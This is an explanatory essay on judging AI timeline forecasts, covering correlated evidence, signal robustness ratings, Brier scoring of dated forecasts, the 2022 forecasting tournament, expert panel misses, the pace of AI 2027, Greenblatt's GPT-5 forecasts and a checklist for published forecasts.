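Real signals usually fall between these extremes, so the right ratio for each one depends on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose she sees an impressive model release, then a surge in investment, then an earlier date on a forecasting platform. Investors respond to the release, and the platform's users respond to both. Without an impressive release, the chance of a surge is only 5%. Without both a release and a surge, the chance of an earlier platform date is also 5%.

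| Signal | Chance if AI will automate coding by the date | Chance if it won't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressive release | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| Investment surge, seen alone | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Earlier platform date, seen alone | 46% | 22% | 2.1 |
| Investment surge, given the release | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Earlier platform date, given the release and the surge | 90% | 85% | 1.06 |

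Each signal roughly doubles the odds if it is the only one she sees. Once she knows about the release, she should use the ratios in the last two rows for the other signals. The odds are then 2 × 1.14 × 1.06, or about 2.4 to 1, which is 71%. Multiplying the three single-signal ratios instead would wrongly give odds of about 8.6 to 1, or 90%.

If investors had not responded to the release, the ratio would have been 20% divided by 30%, or two thirds, and her estimate would have fallen from 67% to 57%. The surge would have raised it only to 70%, because a signal that usually follows another is less informative when it appears than when it doesn't.

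AI investment and model releases influence each other. Money that companies committed in 2024 helped pay for the models of 2026, and those models are attracting the money for the models of 2028. Forecasters watch both, and their forecasts influence them too. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that chip companies planned around. An optimistic AI forecast can likewise attract money and staff, which makes it more likely to come true.

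A forecaster can handle this circularity by starting with the most direct evidence of what models can do, then asking what she would have expected every other signal to be, given that evidence. The four largest technology companies spent 84% more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If she already expected a rise of about 80%, given how good the models were, this figure should hardly change her estimate. But spending also helps determine how much computing power companies will have in 2028, which she can't learn from current models. She should use spending to estimate that computing power, not as further evidence that today's models are good.

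Forecasts can duplicate one another in the same way. Mowshowitz describes how many people revised their timelines in November 2026 in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, including the AI 2027 group, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A reader who has already taken METR's finding into account should change her estimate little in response to these revisions, because if METR is wrong, all of these forecasters have moved too far.

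### How robust each signal is

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, rates how robust the main signals are. It is a synthesis rather than a systematic review because most of the literature is on blogs, forums and forecasting sites. Between October and December 2025, language models wrote most of the text from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors then checked the facts and citations and found that the models had sometimes cited papers that did not exist.

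| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation, according to the review |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | High | Capability needs more than compute |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| Forecasts moving to earlier dates | High | Definitions differ and participants may be biased |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods could break them |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and very sensitive to assumptions |
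| Economic effects | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute and data grow. They have held over a very wide range, but better prediction doesn't translate directly into an ability such as managing a software project.

Sarma and colleagues say they based these ratings on each signal's consistency and independence, "not its predictive accuracy for specific timelines". A high rating for investment therefore doesn't mean that present spending favours 2028 over 2035, and they give dates themselves the lowest rating.

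The high ratings may also overstate how independent the signals are. The review describes a circular relationship between companies' investments and their forecasts. It also calls surveys, markets and compute-based models independent methods, and argues that the move to earlier dates is more convincing because all three show it. But the researchers who answer surveys have used the same new AI models as market traders, and many forecasters read the compute-based models. The review warns elsewhere that people in this field share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Agreement between the methods is still evidence, but much weaker evidence than three separate confirmations would be.

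### Scoring a forecast with dates

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting 100% would give her an expected score of 0.30, and reporting 50% would give her 0.25.

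One can score a forecast spread over many years by splitting it into yes-or-no questions with different deadlines. For example, one forecaster might give an event a 20% chance by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028, while a more sceptical one gives it 5%, 15% and 30%.

| When the event happens | First forecaster's average score | Sceptic's average score |
|---|---|---|
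| During 2027 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| After 2028 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

At the end of 2026 the event has not happened in either case, and only one question has closed. On that question the first forecaster scores 0.04 and the sceptic scores 0.0025, where lower is better. The sceptic is therefore ahead at this point, even if the event is about to happen and her final score will be much worse than the first forecaster's.

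Questions with distant deadlines create the opposite problem, because they can close early only if the answer is yes. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are famous open problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. Todd reported in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, though formally validating the result could take several years. If the question closes with a yes, the median expert will score 0.16. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, which would score 0.04 or better, and another quarter gave 30% or less, which would score 0.49 or worse.

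If AI never solves or helps to solve one of these problems, the question about it can't be scored until 2040. Anyone who grades only the questions that have already closed from such a panel will therefore conclude that the experts underestimated progress, even if their forecasts as a whole were well calibrated.

### The tournament of 2022

The longest systematic record comes from a tournament that began in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to close. Four of these were about AI. Three were about scores on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The Brier scores treat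 each outcome as a yes-or-no event.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Their Brier score | Experts | Their Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, far better than either group. Because all four outcomes happened, answering 100% every time would have scored a perfect 0. A list of surprising events is therefore a poor test of skill, since anyone who expects a lot to happen will score well on it.

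Both the experts and the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. The experts overestimated progress by more on both questions, so their greater accuracy on AI may have come at least partly from a general optimism about technology. Over all the closed questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

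Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, as one would expect if people make different mistakes, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits such a rule. Trend rules can do badly on other questions, as when the doubling rule for GPT releases missed GPT-5 by more than three years.

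The tournament also showed almost no correlation between people's short-term forecasting scores and their views about long-term risks. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore little reason to trust someone's forecast for 2040.

### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, LEAP, began in 2025, after AI development had already sped up, but its members still underestimated progress. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

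Beating the forecast by five years is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. With so few problems, chance could easily move the score by 12 percentage points in either direction. But even a score of 21% would have been above the forecast for 2026.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast what the time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

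The median expert also expected a horizon of eight hours at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. GPT-6 Astra may have reached it in September 2026, within five months of the forecasts, since its horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success implies one of roughly eight hours at 80%.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, while most of the panel predicted slower progress. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. An event that the scenario placed in December 2026, 20 months after publication, would come about two months late at 90% of the pace and almost nine months late, in August 2027, at 70%.

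These percentages depend on the averaging method. The February figure combined the predictions by category. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the choice of method affected the result about as much as the next six months of evidence did. The August figure also left out some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025, which were among the scenario's worst misses.

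That miss concerned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks models to fix real faults in open-source software. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. As Todd points out, its leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Respondents to a separate survey about 2025 also overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue. They expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified at the end of the year, when it was 81%, and about half as much revenue as the AI companies earned.

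Kokotajlo and colleagues based their scenario on the year they considered most likely, but their median estimates were later. The scenario should therefore run ahead of events more often than not, and its record looks better when judged on that basis.

The measure that matters most for the scenario's later chapters is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that this speed-up was behind the scenario's schedule. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that it was five months ahead, if METR is right about Anthropic.

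### Greenblatt and GPT-5

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has made forecasting errors in both directions. At the start of 2025 he saw reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. By July he expected GPT-5 to reach only 2 hours and 45 minutes. The previous model, o3, was four months older and had a horizon of about 1.5 hours. Horizons had been doubling every four months, so he estimated three hours for GPT-5 and then lowered the figure slightly. He said in advance that a horizon above six hours would be a sign of unusually fast progress.

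METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes. His forecast was too high by only about one month of progress at the pace he assumed, and it was well within METR's range of 1 to 4.5 hours.

He then lengthened his timelines in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), lowering his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years.

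Time horizons grew much faster than he forecast. At his rate, the horizon would have been about 11 hours when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, but it was about 40. He would not have expected 40 hours until July 2027, so after 13 months his forecast was ten months behind. Even the 135-day doubling time he had measured for 2025 would have given only 17 hours. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but that change is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

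Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success by the start of 2028, and calculated that this would require horizons to double every 96 days. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the 50% horizon doubled every 95 days on average. The pace he considered unlikely has held so far, with more than a year left before the start of 2028.

One of his main reasons for changing his original 25% for 2029 was that he expected slower growth, and in 2026 that expectation turned out to be wrong. He could still have been right to change it, because he also thought that full automation of research engineering would probably come more than a year after the one-month horizon, and nobody can check that yet.

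### Which way the errors ran

Since 2022, most forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue have been too slow. Todd, whose own forecasts were also too slow, gives two reasons. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a typical benchmark, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

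Other forecasts were too fast, including *AI 2027*, Greenblatt's hopes for early 2025, and almost all forecasts of SWE-bench Verified. Leaders of AI companies also expected progress slightly too soon. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. His forecast that the leading AI companies will reach $225 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

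Earlier forecasts usually expected too much. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the forecast.

The timing of a review also affects which errors it finds. Todd wrote in October 2026, when progress could already have exceeded a year-end forecast but could not yet have fallen short of it. If ten forecasters set targets for December, half too low and half too high, a reviewer in October may see five beaten targets and no missed ones. This timing can't explain the olympiad result or a FrontierMath score three times the forecast, but it does make the errors look more uniform than they are.

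Revisions provide another test. If a forecaster expects to raise a probability next month, she should raise it now, so nobody should be able to predict which way her next revision will go. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, then moved them earlier three times in 2026, in April, August and November. In April it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. Three moves in a row in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the 2026 revisions are only weak evidence that its forecasts reacted too slowly.

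If past forecasts underestimated how fast a measure would grow, it makes sense to assume faster growth in future forecasts of it. It makes less sense to move the date for automated coding by the same amount, because that date also depends on how capable AI must be to replace engineers, and no forecast that has closed so far tests that threshold.

### A checklist for published forecasts

Six questions reveal most of the problems in a published forecast. The answers here are for the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

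1. What exactly has to happen, and who decides whether it has? The group defines the event clearly, but by a choice that no company actually has to make. The evidence would also be inside the company, so people could disagree for months about whether it had happened.

2. Which data count, and did the forecaster choose the rule before seeing the result? The forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, although other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

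3. How far does the answer move if one input changes? METR said it would not be surprised if the true pace were 1.3 times the old one. If AI still caused 80% of the increase, AI's own effect would be a factor of about 1.2 instead of 1.7. That is the value the group assumed for May, so its calculations would start about six months further back.

4. What does the forecast assume? It assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a reader who expects one should give 2027 a lower probability.

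5. How much do the supporting signals overlap? The group used several methods, but it names METR's report as its biggest single source of evidence. Agreement among the methods says little about whether that report is right.

6. What observation would change the forecast, and when could anyone make it? The group's full model gives February 2027 as its median, so a new assessment that spring would be an early test. If Anthropic's pace were still only about twice the old one, that would count against the model. A sceptic should be able to answer this question too. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects a long wait should reconsider if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own, or automates more than half of AI research.
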